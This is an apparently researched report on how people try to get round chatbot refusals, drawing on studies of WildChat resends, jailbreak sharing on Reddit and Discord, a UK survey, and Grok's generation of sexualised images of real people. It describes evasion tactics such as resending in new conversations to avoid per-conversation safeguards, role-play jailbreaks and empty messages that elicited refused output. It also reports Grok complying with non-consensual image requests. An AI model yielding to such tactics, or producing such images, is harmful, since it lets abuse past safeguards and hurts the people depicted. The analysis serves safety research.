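The published totals can't show how many of the 200 users were enthusiasts and how many were trying to get round the rules. A user could also be both, for instance by opening every erotic story with the same jailbreak. Gupta and colleagues say they don't know why people generated these stories or whether they shared them, and that finding out would require interviews.

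They say they can't settle whether the pattern extends beyond WildChat, but they think it likely that similar users are compulsively generating fiction with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They point to people on Reddit who describe themselves as addicted to AI story generators. These posts show that such users exist elsewhere, but not how many there are or how much traffic they produce.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that creative writing was less common among their most active WildChat addresses (14.9% of conversations) than among their least active (21.6%). This seems to contradict the idea that heavy users drive fiction even within WildChat, but the likely explanation is that their data had a cut-off of 161 conversations per address and lacked toxic conversations. The top 2% in the count by Gupta and colleagues averaged about 770 each, so the comparison probably left out most of the heaviest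 fiction writers.

In Hicke and Tomlinson's Bing Copilot data, creative writing made up only 6.4% of conversations even among the heaviest users. Copilot may well have had infinite story demanders in 2024, but they can't have produced anywhere near a quarter of all traffic, as about 200 users did in the English part of WildChat.

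## What WildChat users do after a refusal

A user who keeps sending the same story prompt may be enjoying the results or trying to get past a series of refusals. Deshmukh and colleagues looked at how the chatbot replied to each prompt and what users sent next. Kireyev did something similar for conversations on any subject.

When a chatbot refuses a request, such as one for a poem mocking the user's boss, the user can respond in several ways that are easy to confuse.

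| Response | Invented example | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Resending | The user sends the same words again | Deshmukh and colleagues, for stories |
| Rewording | The user asks for "a funny poem about a manager" | Kireyev, in one category with resending |
| Adding a jailbreak | The user tells the chatbot to play a poet who never says no | Kireyev, in one category with threats and manipulation |
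| Asking for something worse | The user asks for a poem that will frighten the boss | Neither |

Resending and rewording are both retries, because the user still wants the same thing. "Escalation" can mean using stronger tactics, such as a jailbreak, or making a more harmful request, and a user can do either without the other.

Some researchers also use "escalation" to mean rising emotion. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users who followed a five-phase script, from mild detachment to openly challenging the chatbot and finally moral disengagement. They added the script because some simulated users had turned hostile at once and others had stayed emotionally flat. Such a test can expose weaknesses in a chatbot, but because the script makes the simulated users escalate, only records of real conversations can show whether real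 users do.

### Linking each prompt to an earlier version

Deshmukh and colleagues used a language model to pick out story requests from the English prompts of at least 20 words in the larger WildChat release. The model selected 275,635 prompts. In a hand check of 100 prompts, it missed no story requests, but 22% of its picks were wrong.

To find versions of the same prompt, the researchers cut each text into overlapping three-word sequences and grouped prompts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5. This means that at least half of the distinct sequences found in either prompt appeared in both. They compared only the first 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each prompt.

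They then sorted each group by time and linked every prompt to the most similar earlier one, this time comparing the full texts. The links form a tree with the earliest prompt at its root. The prompts in this invented example are shorter than the 20-word minimum to keep the counting simple.

| Order | Prompt | Linked to | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a story about a dragon who bakes bread for the village | none (root) | none |
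| 2 | Write a story about a dragon who bakes bread for the king | 1 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| 3 | Write a story about a dragon who bakes cakes for the king | 2 | 7/13 = 0.54 |
| 4 | Write a story about a dragon who bakes bread for the village school | 1 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| 5 | Write a story about a dragon who bakes cakes for the king | 3 | 10/10 = 1 |

Prompts 1 and 3 have a similarity of only 6/14, or 0.43, but they are in the same group because both resemble prompt 2. With prompt 4, the user returns to the first version and starts a new branch. Prompt 5 repeats prompt 3. If the chatbot had refused prompt 3 and the repeat came within two hours, prompt 5 would count as a resend after a refusal.

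About a quarter of the story prompts resembled no other prompt. The rest formed 24,291 trees after the researchers cut the weakest links. The median tree has three prompts and the largest has 1,811.

Deshmukh and colleagues used the same groups to decide which addresses to merge into one inferred user. They thought one person using several networks or VPNs was a simpler explanation than many people sending nearly the same text. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs of prompts by hand and agreed with the grouping every time. This confirms that the method recognises versions of the same prompt, but not that one person wrote them.

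### Resends after a refusal

The chatbots refused about 23% of explicit story prompts and 1.9% of other story prompts. If these rates hold for all 275,635 story prompts, the chatbots refused about 30,500, nine in ten of them explicit. The findings on refusal therefore mostly describe people who wanted sexual stories. Refusals are much rarer in WildChat as a whole. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts them at under 1% of replies, compared with about 2.5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

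After a refusal, 17% of users' next prompts repeated the previous one within 120 minutes, with at most trivial differences. After an answer, 8% did. These figures cover only prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues call "sensitive", a term they don't define. Users presumably repeated answered prompts to get another version of the story. At that 8% rate, nearly half of the repeats after refusals would have happened even if the chatbot had answered.

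The 17% is a share of the prompts that followed a refusal, not the share of refusals that led to a resend. It leaves out everyone who gave up, as well as short replies such as "try again", which fall below the 20-word minimum.

Both percentages come from comparisons within users, so differences between users aren't mistaken for an effect of refusals. For example, two users might send 100 prompts each. One gets 80 refusals and resends half of the refused prompts and half of the answered ones. The other gets 20 refusals and never resends. Across both users, 40 of the 100 refusals are followed by a resend, but only 10 of the 100 answers are. Refusals would seem to quadruple resending, although they had no effect on either user.

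Deshmukh and colleagues instead compared each user's resend rate after refusals with the same user's rate after answers. They also balanced the figures by tree, presumably so that one very large tree could not dominate. The comparison excludes users who got only refusals or only answers. It also controls for differences between users but not between prompts. A user's refused prompts are probably more explicit than their answered ones, and the user may care more about getting those stories.

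The main drawback for this report's question is that a within-user average gives someone with ten prompts as much weight as someone with thousands. The 17% therefore describes a typical user in the comparison, and the heaviest users could resend far more or less often without changing it much.

### The odds of trying again

For the average user, about 36% of resends after a refusal got an answer. Among users who had resent prompts both in the same conversation and in a new one, 7% of resends in the same conversation succeeded, compared with 28% in a new one.

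A likely reason is that a chatbot processes the whole conversation, including its own earlier refusal, before each reply. DeVilling (2025), in *The Violation State*, found a stronger form of this effect in ChatGPT's image tools. After one refusal on copyright grounds, ChatGPT also declined unrelated image requests for the rest of the session. The experiment was small and involved a different task, so it supports the explanation for WildChat but doesn't confirm it.

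Errors in detecting refusals could inflate these success rates. If the detector mistakes an answer for a refusal, the next answer to the same prompt looks like a successful resend. Deshmukh and colleagues used WildGuard, an open moderation model. Kireyev used WildGuard and a newer OpenAI model, and their labels matched for 89% of first replies.

Even if each try is unlikely to succeed, repeated tries raise the chance that at least one will. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.28, the chance after three tries is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. With p = 0.07, it is about 20% after three tries and about 52% after ten.

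Real attempts are not independent, because some prompts are much more likely to get through than others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at several randomness settings. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 72–82% of prompts got the same label all 20 times. With Llama 3.1 8B, the labels varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

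These models are much smaller than the ones used in WildChat, but if the same pattern held there, repeated attempts would be much less useful. An average success rate of 28% leaves open a wide range of odds for a user who keeps trying.

| How success varies between prompts | Chance that a second try works if the first fails | Chance that at least one of three works |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 28% chance | 28% | 63% |
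| Half have a 56% chance, half have none | 17% | 46% |
| 28% always work, the rest never do | 0% | 28% |

If the average success rate stays at 28%, three tries in new conversations will succeed at least once no more than 63% of the time, because any variation between prompts lowers the result. Each failure also makes it more likely that the prompt will never work. Retrying helps mainly with borderline requests, which the chatbot sometimes answers. Kireyev gives an example from GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. The same request for a fan-fiction episode based on the film *Encanto* appears word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused it in nine.

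### Whether refusals lead to jailbreaks

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people typically use jailbreaks from the start, not in reaction to a refusal. They located the first jailbreak prompt in every tree that had one, and 83.1% of these prompts were at the root.

The size of the trees points the same way, since explicit ones were larger than others even where the chatbot had refused nothing.

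However, the 83.1% is probably too high because of how the trees are built. If a user puts a jailbreak in front of a refused prompt, the old and new prompts share only the original request. When the jailbreak is longer than the request, the similarity falls below 0.5 and the new prompt usually starts its own tree with the jailbreak at the root, so a reaction to a refusal looks like a fresh start. The median story prompt has 114 words, and a copied jailbreak can easily be longer.

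If a user keeps a long jailbreak and replaces only the short story request after it, most of the text stays the same, so unrelated stories can end up in one tree with the jailbreak at the root. A user who opens with a jailbreak may have learned to do so from refusals in earlier trees, or on ChatGPT itself.

Kireyev gives better evidence that some people turn to jailbreaks after a refusal. A language model sorted users' next messages in the same conversation by what the user was doing. After a refusal, 19.5% of non-empty messages used a jailbreak or a related tactic, such as manipulation or threats, compared with 6.5% after an answer. Part of the gap may arise because people who send riskier prompts are refused more often and are probably readier to use jailbreaks anyway. Unlike the resend rates, these percentages do not compare users with themselves.

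Neither study shows whether users ask for worse things over time. Deshmukh and colleagues found that, among users who wrote both kinds of story, 42% of trees with five to nine prompts contained explicit prompts, compared with 76% of trees with 50 or more. This difference doesn't show escalation, because a longer tree has more chances to contain an explicit prompt. If every prompt had the same 10% chance of being explicit, 41% of five-prompt trees and more than 99% of 50-prompt trees would contain at least one.

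Indirect evidence from ordinary use also counts against gradual escalation. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Bing Copilot users changed very little over six months, and that people who became heavy users already behaved differently early on. They measured tasks, subjects and message complexity, not harmful requests, but if those habits are so stable, it would be surprising if many people drifted steadily from harmless requests to dangerous ones.

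### Refusals outside fiction

Most refusals ended the conversation. Kireyev's main analysis covers 13 sets of conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with a single model. The sets include any English conversation whose first message scored above a very low threshold on OpenAI's moderation classifier. The chatbot refused that message in 22,242 conversations, and the user wrote again in 3,046 of them. The shares below are calculated from Kireyev's published counts and percentages.

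| What the user did next in the same conversation | Conversations | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19,196 | 86% |
| Resent or reworded the request | about 1,550 | 7% |
| Used a jailbreak, manipulation or threats | about 520 | 2% |
| Sent an empty message | 395 | 2% |
| Complained, changed the subject or did something else | about 590 | 3% |

Retries and jailbreaks made up 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal. But only a small minority of refused users wrote anything, so the 78% alone would make refused users as a group seem far more persistent than they were.

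Many of the conversations that ended after a refusal would have ended anyway. Kireyev estimated the effect of refusal by comparing near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 sets, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the late-2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that about 14% of users wrote again after a refusal and about 28% would have done so if the model had answered.

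A user who ends a conversation after a refusal may try again in a new one. In the three largest WildChat sets, Kireyev paired refused prompts with similar prompts that the model had answered in another conversation. The same IP address had sent both prompts in 77–84% of pairs. The answer may have come before the refusal in some pairs, so not every pair is necessarily a successful retry. Still, people often sent nearly the same text in separate conversations, and not only for fiction.

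Users can also take a request to another company's chatbot, and the first company's log won't record that. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had met refusals, and interviewed six of the 32. One came to accept that ChatGPT had been right to send him to professional help. Another switched to Google's Gemini, which she found less deep but willing to offer some guidance. Six interviews can't show how common switching is, and people seeking support are very different from people trying to get forbidden content. In both groups, though, someone who disappears from a log after a refusal may have switched to another service.

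### How unevenly people persist

One inferred user has about 23% of the trees. The published standard deviation implies that nobody else has more than about 2,400 trees, or 10% of the total. Three-quarters of inferred users have at most two trees each, so the other quarter must have at least 89% of the total.

The top user's lead may be partly an effect of merging. The largest merged group has the most chances to absorb further addresses, so merging tends to produce one "user" far ahead of the rest.

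A count of trees also doesn't measure persistence against refusals. Someone who gets two versions of each of a thousand stories has a thousand trees and may never have met a refusal, while someone who fights the same refusal for months may have only one. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report what share of the resends after refusals came from the heaviest users, so it is unclear how far those users account for this persistence in fiction.

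Kireyev found a clearer sign of a persistent group in one of his datasets, the conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. When he matched near-identical prompts, users were, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, by an estimated 7 percentage points. When he allowed only pairs from different addresses, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. He concludes that the extra persistence came from particular people repeating themselves. In one pair, the same copy of the Do Anything Now prompt came from the same address twice in a month, and the conversation ended when the model refused but continued when it answered.

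Empty messages were also concentrated in this dataset, where they made up 41% of the messages that followed a refusal, compared with no more than 5.5% in any of the other 12. An empty message prompts the chatbot to reply again, and in a spot check the chatbot often produced what it had just refused. The published percentages don't show whether a fairly small group had picked up the habit or many people had discovered it separately.

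### Safeguards that see only one conversation

When Deshmukh and colleagues linked a prompt to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. This is a serious problem for safeguards that examine each conversation separately. A system that steps in after three refusals in one conversation would never act against someone who starts a new conversation after each refusal, and ending the conversation wouldn't stop them either.

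The 94.2% figure overstates how much persistence happens across conversations, because the researchers looked for long prompts that closely resemble one another and deliberately left out follow-up requests to change a story, such as "make it about a cat". Most of the retries that Kireyev counted within conversations would also be missing if they were short. But a safeguard limited to one conversation would still miss a great deal, including the resends that are more likely to succeed.

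A safeguard that linked conversations by their text alone and treated every near-copy as an attack would mainly flag people rewriting stories. The chatbots answered roughly nine in ten of the story prompts, so most people who sent a similar prompt in a new conversation were probably asking for another version. To find users who persist after a refusal, the safeguard would also have to record which requests the chatbot refused and who sent them.

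## How many people try jailbreaks, and how many keep writing them

Chatbot logs cover only the people who visited one site, so they are a poor guide to how many people have ever tried a jailbreak. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, asked a sample of British adults about this instead. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, counted the accounts that posted jailbreaks on forums and websites.

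People can use a jailbreak without having written it, or write one and never share it. In 2023, Alex Albert ran a website called JailbreakChat, where he posted prompts from Reddit and other forums along with some of his own. According to Fortune (2023), visitors could add jailbreaks, try existing ones and vote on how well they worked. Albert said his newsletter had several thousand followers, but Shen and colleagues found only 79 jailbreaks on the site.

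### A quarter of regular users in a British survey

Grosse and Ebert ran their survey in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first screened 3,270 adults who roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (36%) used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. After dropping people who rushed, failed a quality check or turned out not to use chatbots, they had complete questionnaires from 906 of these regular users.

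Participants first said whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task. Those who said yes were then asked whether they had ever tried to make a chatbot "output something it intentionally refused to at first". The questions did not mention jailbreaks because many people who get round a refusal wouldn't call it that.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never met a refusal | 483 | 58% |
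| Met a refusal but never tried to get round it | 107 | 13% |
| Tried once | 114 | 14% |
| Tried several times | 117 | 14% |
| Met a refusal but gave no clear answer about trying | 13 | 2% |
| Total | 834 | 100% |

The 231 people who had tried to get round a refusal are 28% of the 834 in the table and 25% of all 906 participants. About 36% of British adults were regular users, so roughly one British adult in ten was a regular user who had tried this.

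Grosse and Ebert found that two-thirds of the 351 people who had met a refusal had tried to get round one. Kireyev found that 86% of refused users sent nothing more in that conversation. Both can be true because Grosse and Ebert asked about a person's whole history with chatbots, while Kireyev counted single refusals. Someone who gave up after nine refusals and tried to get round a tenth would be among the two-thirds, despite sending nothing more in nine of the ten conversations.

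The question also covers much more than jailbreaks, since rewording a request or sending it again would count. One participant had wanted help with a book that contained a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. The share who had used a jailbreak in the narrower sense is therefore probably below a quarter. People who had never met a refusal didn't see the second question, so the share could be higher only if many of them had used jailbreaks. Some users do paste in a copied jailbreak from the start, but they are unlikely to outnumber those who only reworded a request.

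The three main reasons people gave were exploring what the chatbot could do or where its limits were (129 people), fun (121) and getting a particular piece of information (120). Of the 231 people, 103 gave more than one reason. The survey did not cover what the information was, so its figures do not separate people who wanted a medical dose from people who wanted a recipe for a poison.

About 32% of the men had tried, compared with 16% of the women. Very new and very long-standing users were also more likely to report having tried than those in between, though Grosse and Ebert don't give the rates. The question asked whether users had ever tried, so a higher rate is expected among long-standing users, who have had more time to meet a refusal. The result for new users is more surprising and may reflect curiosity about a new technology. However, when the researchers combined these characteristics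 with others in a regression, none of them significantly predicted who had tried.

### What people forget or hide

Self-reports can be too low or too high. People may forget having reworded a request a year earlier, or mistake a technical failure for a refusal. 47 participants said they had recognised the refusal from an error message. In an early test, three volunteers found all four questions on the subject unclear, so Grosse and Ebert rewrote them and tested them on four more people.

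The survey was anonymous, which makes people more willing to admit to embarrassing behaviour. But anyone who had sought help with a serious crime still had good reason to answer no, or to say they were only curious. Paid survey-takers may also be more comfortable with technology than the average chatbot user, which would make the estimate too high. The researchers' sampling error of 3–4 percentage points doesn't account for any of these problems.

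The answers are even less informative about persistence. The results report the answer "Yes, frequently" as trying "several times", and the only other "yes" option on the questionnaire was "Yes, once". A person who had tried twice had to choose between them, and a person who tried every day gave the same answer as one who had tried five times. The sample was also too small to study rare behaviour. If one regular user in 200 were a persistent heavy user, the survey would have reached only four or five of them.

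### The accounts that share jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues looked for jailbreaks in places where people share prompts. From December 2022 to December 2023, they collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, three websites, two existing datasets and six Discord servers, which are separate chat communities that people join by invitation. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them.

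Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 (11%) posted at least one jailbreak, but this share depends on where the researchers looked. On two of the Reddit forums, they collected only jailbreaks, so every account counted as a jailbreak sharer. On FlowGPT, a website where people share prompts of all kinds, 254 of 3,505 accounts (7%) had posted a jailbreak. In the prompt library of AIPRM, a browser extension, 23 of 2,777 accounts (less than 1%) had.

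Of the 803 accounts, 632 (79%) shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 kept sharing for more than 100 days and posted an average of nine jailbreaks each. These 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, posted about 252 of the 1,405 jailbreaks, or 18%. Their share rises to 19% if the 81 jailbreaks from sources without account data are excluded.

The 28 were the accounts that lasted longest, and others may have posted more in less time, so the busiest 3.5% of accounts posted at least 19% of the jailbreaks. The published totals also give a maximum of 31%, if each of the 632 one-time sharers posted a single jailbreak. The other 171 accounts would then have posted 692. The 143 of them outside the busiest 28 must have posted at least two each, or 286 in total, which leaves at most 406 for the busiest 28.

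Even 31% is a much weaker concentration than in chatbot use for fiction, where the top 2% of WildChat's fiction users had more than 80% of the conversations. One reason is that there is little point in posting the same jailbreak 500 times, but someone who likes the results may well send it to a chatbot that often. That person would dominate a chatbot log but might never appear in a study of shared jailbreaks.

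Shen and colleagues conclude from the many one-time sharers that amateurs do most of the sharing, rather than professional prompt writers. They may be right, but most people who post on a forum post rarely, whatever the subject. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, or about 1.5 posts each. The jailbreak sharers averaged nearly the same, at 1.6 jailbreaks each.

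As in chatbot logs, one person may appear as several accounts. The data also exclude private groups, where some of the most dedicated writers may have worked. Both problems would make sharing look less concentrated than it was.

The extent to which a few accounts dominated jailbreak posting also varied greatly between communities. On the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, 183 accounts posted 225 jailbreaks. On a Discord server called Spreadsheet Warriors, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks.

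Some of the 1,405 prompts may not be jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, checked 2,674 prompts labeled as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data. Only about a third were universal jailbreaks, which can be combined with any forbidden request. Piet and colleagues excluded 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT, many of them long role-plays meant to produce explicit content. Such a role-play is still a jailbreak if its author wrote it to get past a refusal, so not all of the other two-thirds were mislabeled. But they also found harmless prompts and plain harmful requests in the set, so the true number of jailbreak sharers is probably somewhat below 803.

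### One prolific account, and how jailbreaks spread

The most prolific account belonged to a Discord user who shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers between February and October 2023, or about one a week for 250 days. The user refined the prompts over time, joined in discussions of strategy, and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The WildChat user who restarted the same *Doki Doki* scene thousands of times was persistent in a different way, since the Discord user produced only 36 prompts but shared them all where other people could copy them.

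Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording and found that jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, on average 23 days later. The group containing the original Do Anything Now (DAN) prompt and its close variants first appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. About a month later, variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord.

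Some Discord users asked others not to post a group of prompts that the researchers call "Anarchy" publicly, because they wanted to avoid detection. These prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The websites later became the main source of new jailbreaks, supplying over 75% of them from September 2023 onwards, and some groups of prompts appeared only on FlowGPT.

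Most jailbreaks did not spread far. Of the 131 groups of prompts, 91% had fewer than nine, and these small groups typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups lasted 208 days on average. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt the jailbreaks that work and soon drop the rest.

A successful jailbreak can have many more users than sharers. Only 39 accounts posted prompts from the DAN group, but 531 addresses sent DAN to the chatbots in WildChat, a small service compared with ChatGPT. Banning a prolific writer from a chatbot might slow the supply of new prompts, but it would remove little traffic and leave existing prompts in circulation. A ban on a heavy user would remove a lot of traffic, though everyone else would still have the prompt.

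### Many people trying, few people sending most of the attempts

A handful of people could produce most of the attempts even if a quarter of regular users have tried to get round a refusal. For example, 1,000 regular users might answer the survey roughly as Grosse and Ebert's participants did: 720 have never tried, 140 have tried once, and 140 have tried several times. Both columns below use these answers and differ only in the habits of five people.

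| | No heavy users | Five heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| People who have tried | 280 (28%) | 280 (28%) |
| Attempts by the 140 who tried once | 140 | 140 |
| Attempts by 135 of those who tried several times | 540 (4 each) | 540 (4 each) |
| Attempts by the other five | 20 (4 each) | 2,500 (500 each) |
| All attempts | 700 | 3,180 |
| Share of attempts from the five | 3% | 79% |

In the second column, closing five accounts would prevent 79% of the attempts, but 275 of the 280 people who had tried a jailbreak would still be customers. A provider that instead banned everyone after their first attempt would lose 28% of its regular users. Judging by the survey, most of them were curious, amused or looking for information.

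Neither the survey nor the counts of sharing can show which column is closer to the truth. WildChat's fiction users fit the second column better, but its free, anonymous chatbots probably attracted unusually many heavy users.

### The assumed split between novices and experienced users

Piet and colleagues also divide jailbreak users into "novice" and "experienced", but they assumed this division rather than measuring it. They wanted to know how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date, which requires a record of the jailbreaks people used each day. Companies keep such records private, so the researchers simulated one from archived copies of JailbreakChat, using visitors' votes on 76 jailbreaks during 2023.

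In the simulation, novices choose a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its total votes (upvotes minus downvotes), because they are likely to come across famous ones. Experienced users follow trends, so their choice depends on how fast a jailbreak is gaining votes. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, each equally likely to be chosen by a novice or an experienced user.

Suppose the site lists only two jailbreaks. The older one has 900 votes and gains one a day, while the newer one has 100 and gains nine a day. Novices then choose the older one 90% of the time, and experienced users choose it 10% of the time. The older jailbreak gets half the traffic if the two groups make equal numbers of choices, and 82% if novices make nine in ten.

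The votes don't show that the real split was even, or that people fall into two types at all. The model also has no individuals who return from one day to the next, so an "experienced" user in it is not a persistent heavy user. It would produce the same data if every simulated jailbreak came from a different person.

The assumption may affect the study's results. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% after nine months. With more experienced users, new jailbreaks would have entered the data faster, and the miss rate would probably have risen faster too. Most of the jailbreaks in the test (3,000 of about 3,900) came from the simulation, so the rise is only a rough guide to what a company would see in its own traffic.

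### The end of the main Reddit forum

Shen and colleagues found 183 accounts posting jailbreaks on Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak. This was only 1.4% of its members, which they put at 13,500 in 2023. By the time Reddit banned the subreddit in December 2025, it had more than 229,000 members, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb.

Dai and colleagues found that posts about jailbreak prompts fell from 3.8% of posts on the main ChatGPT forum in March 2023 to 0.4% in late 2025. Interest in jailbreaks may have faded as chatbots became ordinary products, but people may also have moved the discussion to the specialised forum, which has grown. Posts also record only what people find worth discussing, and someone who uses the same jailbreak every night has no reason to keep mentioning it.

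The ban came around the time of WIRED's report on fake sexualised images, *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. WIRED says it alerted Reddit to a request on the forum for an altered photo of a woman, and to the AI-made image that another user supplied. Reddit removed both. It banned the forum under a rule against breaking the site, and neither outlet explains the ban further.

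PiunikaWeb reports that members moved to Discord servers, but it gives no figures. The move would be unsurprising, since people were already sharing jailbreaks there. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 jailbreaks and similar attacks for *PrompTrend* by monitoring public Discord servers, Reddit, GitHub and X between January and May 2025.

No published study appears to have measured whether people attempted fewer jailbreaks after the ban. Newcomers lost an easy place to find jailbreak prompts, so fewer people may have tried one for the first time. A heavy user with a working prompt saved could carry on until the chatbot's maker blocked the prompt or closed the account.

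## Sexualised image requests to Grok on X, counted by account

Requests to the chatbot Grok on the social network X are easier to count by user than requests in chatbot logs, because they are public posts from named accounts. In December 2025 and January 2026, X users asked Grok for huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women, who had not consented. X's terms forbade such content, so these were harmful requests, but many needed no jailbreak.

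### From threats of suspension to a block

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owned X at the time. A user can tag Grok's account in a reply to someone else's photo, and Grok posts its answer in the same thread. In late December, X also added a button for editing any posted image with a text instruction. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January. It had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days.

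X first threatened users with permanent suspension if they made illegal content with Grok. Its safety team issued the warning on 3 January but announced no change to what Grok would produce, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it was blocking all users, including subscribers, from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

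Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November 2026. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's allegation that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treated the outcome of the European Commission's investigation as open.

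### Requests without a jailbreak

The European non-profit AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that users did not have to circumvent anything, because Grok responded to simple, direct requests. The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* says that Grok typically refused to produce nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes.

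It's less clear how often Grok complied. DW reports that Reuters counted 102 public attempts in ten minutes on 2 January. A newsletter, *When Grok Becomes A Liability*, adds that Grok fully met about 21 of them and partly met seven. If so, roughly three-quarters failed, although some may have gone unanswered rather than been refused. These figures are second-hand and cover only ten minutes, but they are a reason for caution about saying that Grok hardly ever refused. A user whose request failed could still ask again.

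X describes its users differently. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes a company statement that people who tried to make sexual material of minors had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The statement concerns Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, and the most serious category of material. Even if it is true of those users, it may not be true of the people who sent ordinary requests to Grok's public account in December.

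### One hour on 7 January

For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, collected posts from a single hour, 10:59 to 11:59 on 7 January, and looked at the accounts behind the image requests. It identified 1,641 requests and analysed 1,625 of them, 1,168 about women and 457 about men. It classed 98% of the requests about women and 66% of those about men as sexualised.

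CIR says that prolific posters were responsible for "substantive proportions" of the abuse, but it doesn't give the number of accounts. It lists the 20 most prolific accounts without saying how many requests each made, or how many made an account a repeat offender. The analysis therefore supports the claim that some accounts stood out, but it doesn't give the share of the abuse that came from the busiest ones, or enough data to calculate it.

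The analysts also checked the locations and opening dates of these 20 accounts. They found at least a rough location for 16, spread over several continents. Six of the 20 were opened in 2025. CIR had suspected that people were opening new accounts to avoid being held responsible, but concedes that this wasn't true of all of them, since several of the top accounts were older. The six are also weak evidence of throwaway accounts, because an account opened in 2025 could be many months old by January 2026.

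An hour is too short to show persistence. Someone who sent 30 requests in that hour and never returned would rank above someone who sent two every day for a month. CIR also searched by keyword, which misses requests with unexpected wording. It describes its findings as indicative.

More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated language. On X, unlike in WildChat, account names could largely show whether one person or many sent these requests, but CIR doesn't say how many accounts sent each repeated phrase.

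### Nine accounts and 669 single cases

A much better count by account came in November 2026 from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), which covers public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after X had introduced both restrictions. X had refused the researchers official access to its data, so they used ten of their own accounts to load Grok's page of replies at random times of day. Each visit returned about 20 of the latest conversations, and they collected roughly 60,000 conversations a day, or just over two million in total.

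Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An openly available AI model flagged 2,643 in which the user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. To limit how many people had to look at the material, only one researcher checked the flagged conversations. That researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In an earlier test on 200 conversations, three of the researchers had agreed fairly well. When they disagreed, it was often because they couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person.

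In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94%, the lower of the study's two estimates. Cases appeared throughout the 37 days and on most days made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, with a peak slightly above 6%.

Fontana and colleagues also counted the cases by account.

| Users who asked Grok for an image | Number | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
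|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most active in confirmed cases | 9 | 309 | 20% |
| Others with two or more cases | 161 | 548 | 36% |
| One case | 669 | 669 | 44% |
| No confirmed case | 19,159 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 19,998 | 1,526 | 100% |

The abuse was spread across many users, but a few produced a large share of it. Of the 839 users with a confirmed case, four in five had only one, and these single-case users produced 44% of the cases. The nine most active users averaged 34 cases each, or nearly one a day in the sample alone. Even if all 57 possibly consensual cases came from these nine users and were excluded, the nine would still account for 17% of the remaining cases.

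The nine users are about 1% of those with a confirmed case, and they produced 20% of the cases. The top 1% of everyone who asked Grok for an image is 200 people. This group includes all 170 repeat requesters and produced 58% of the cases.

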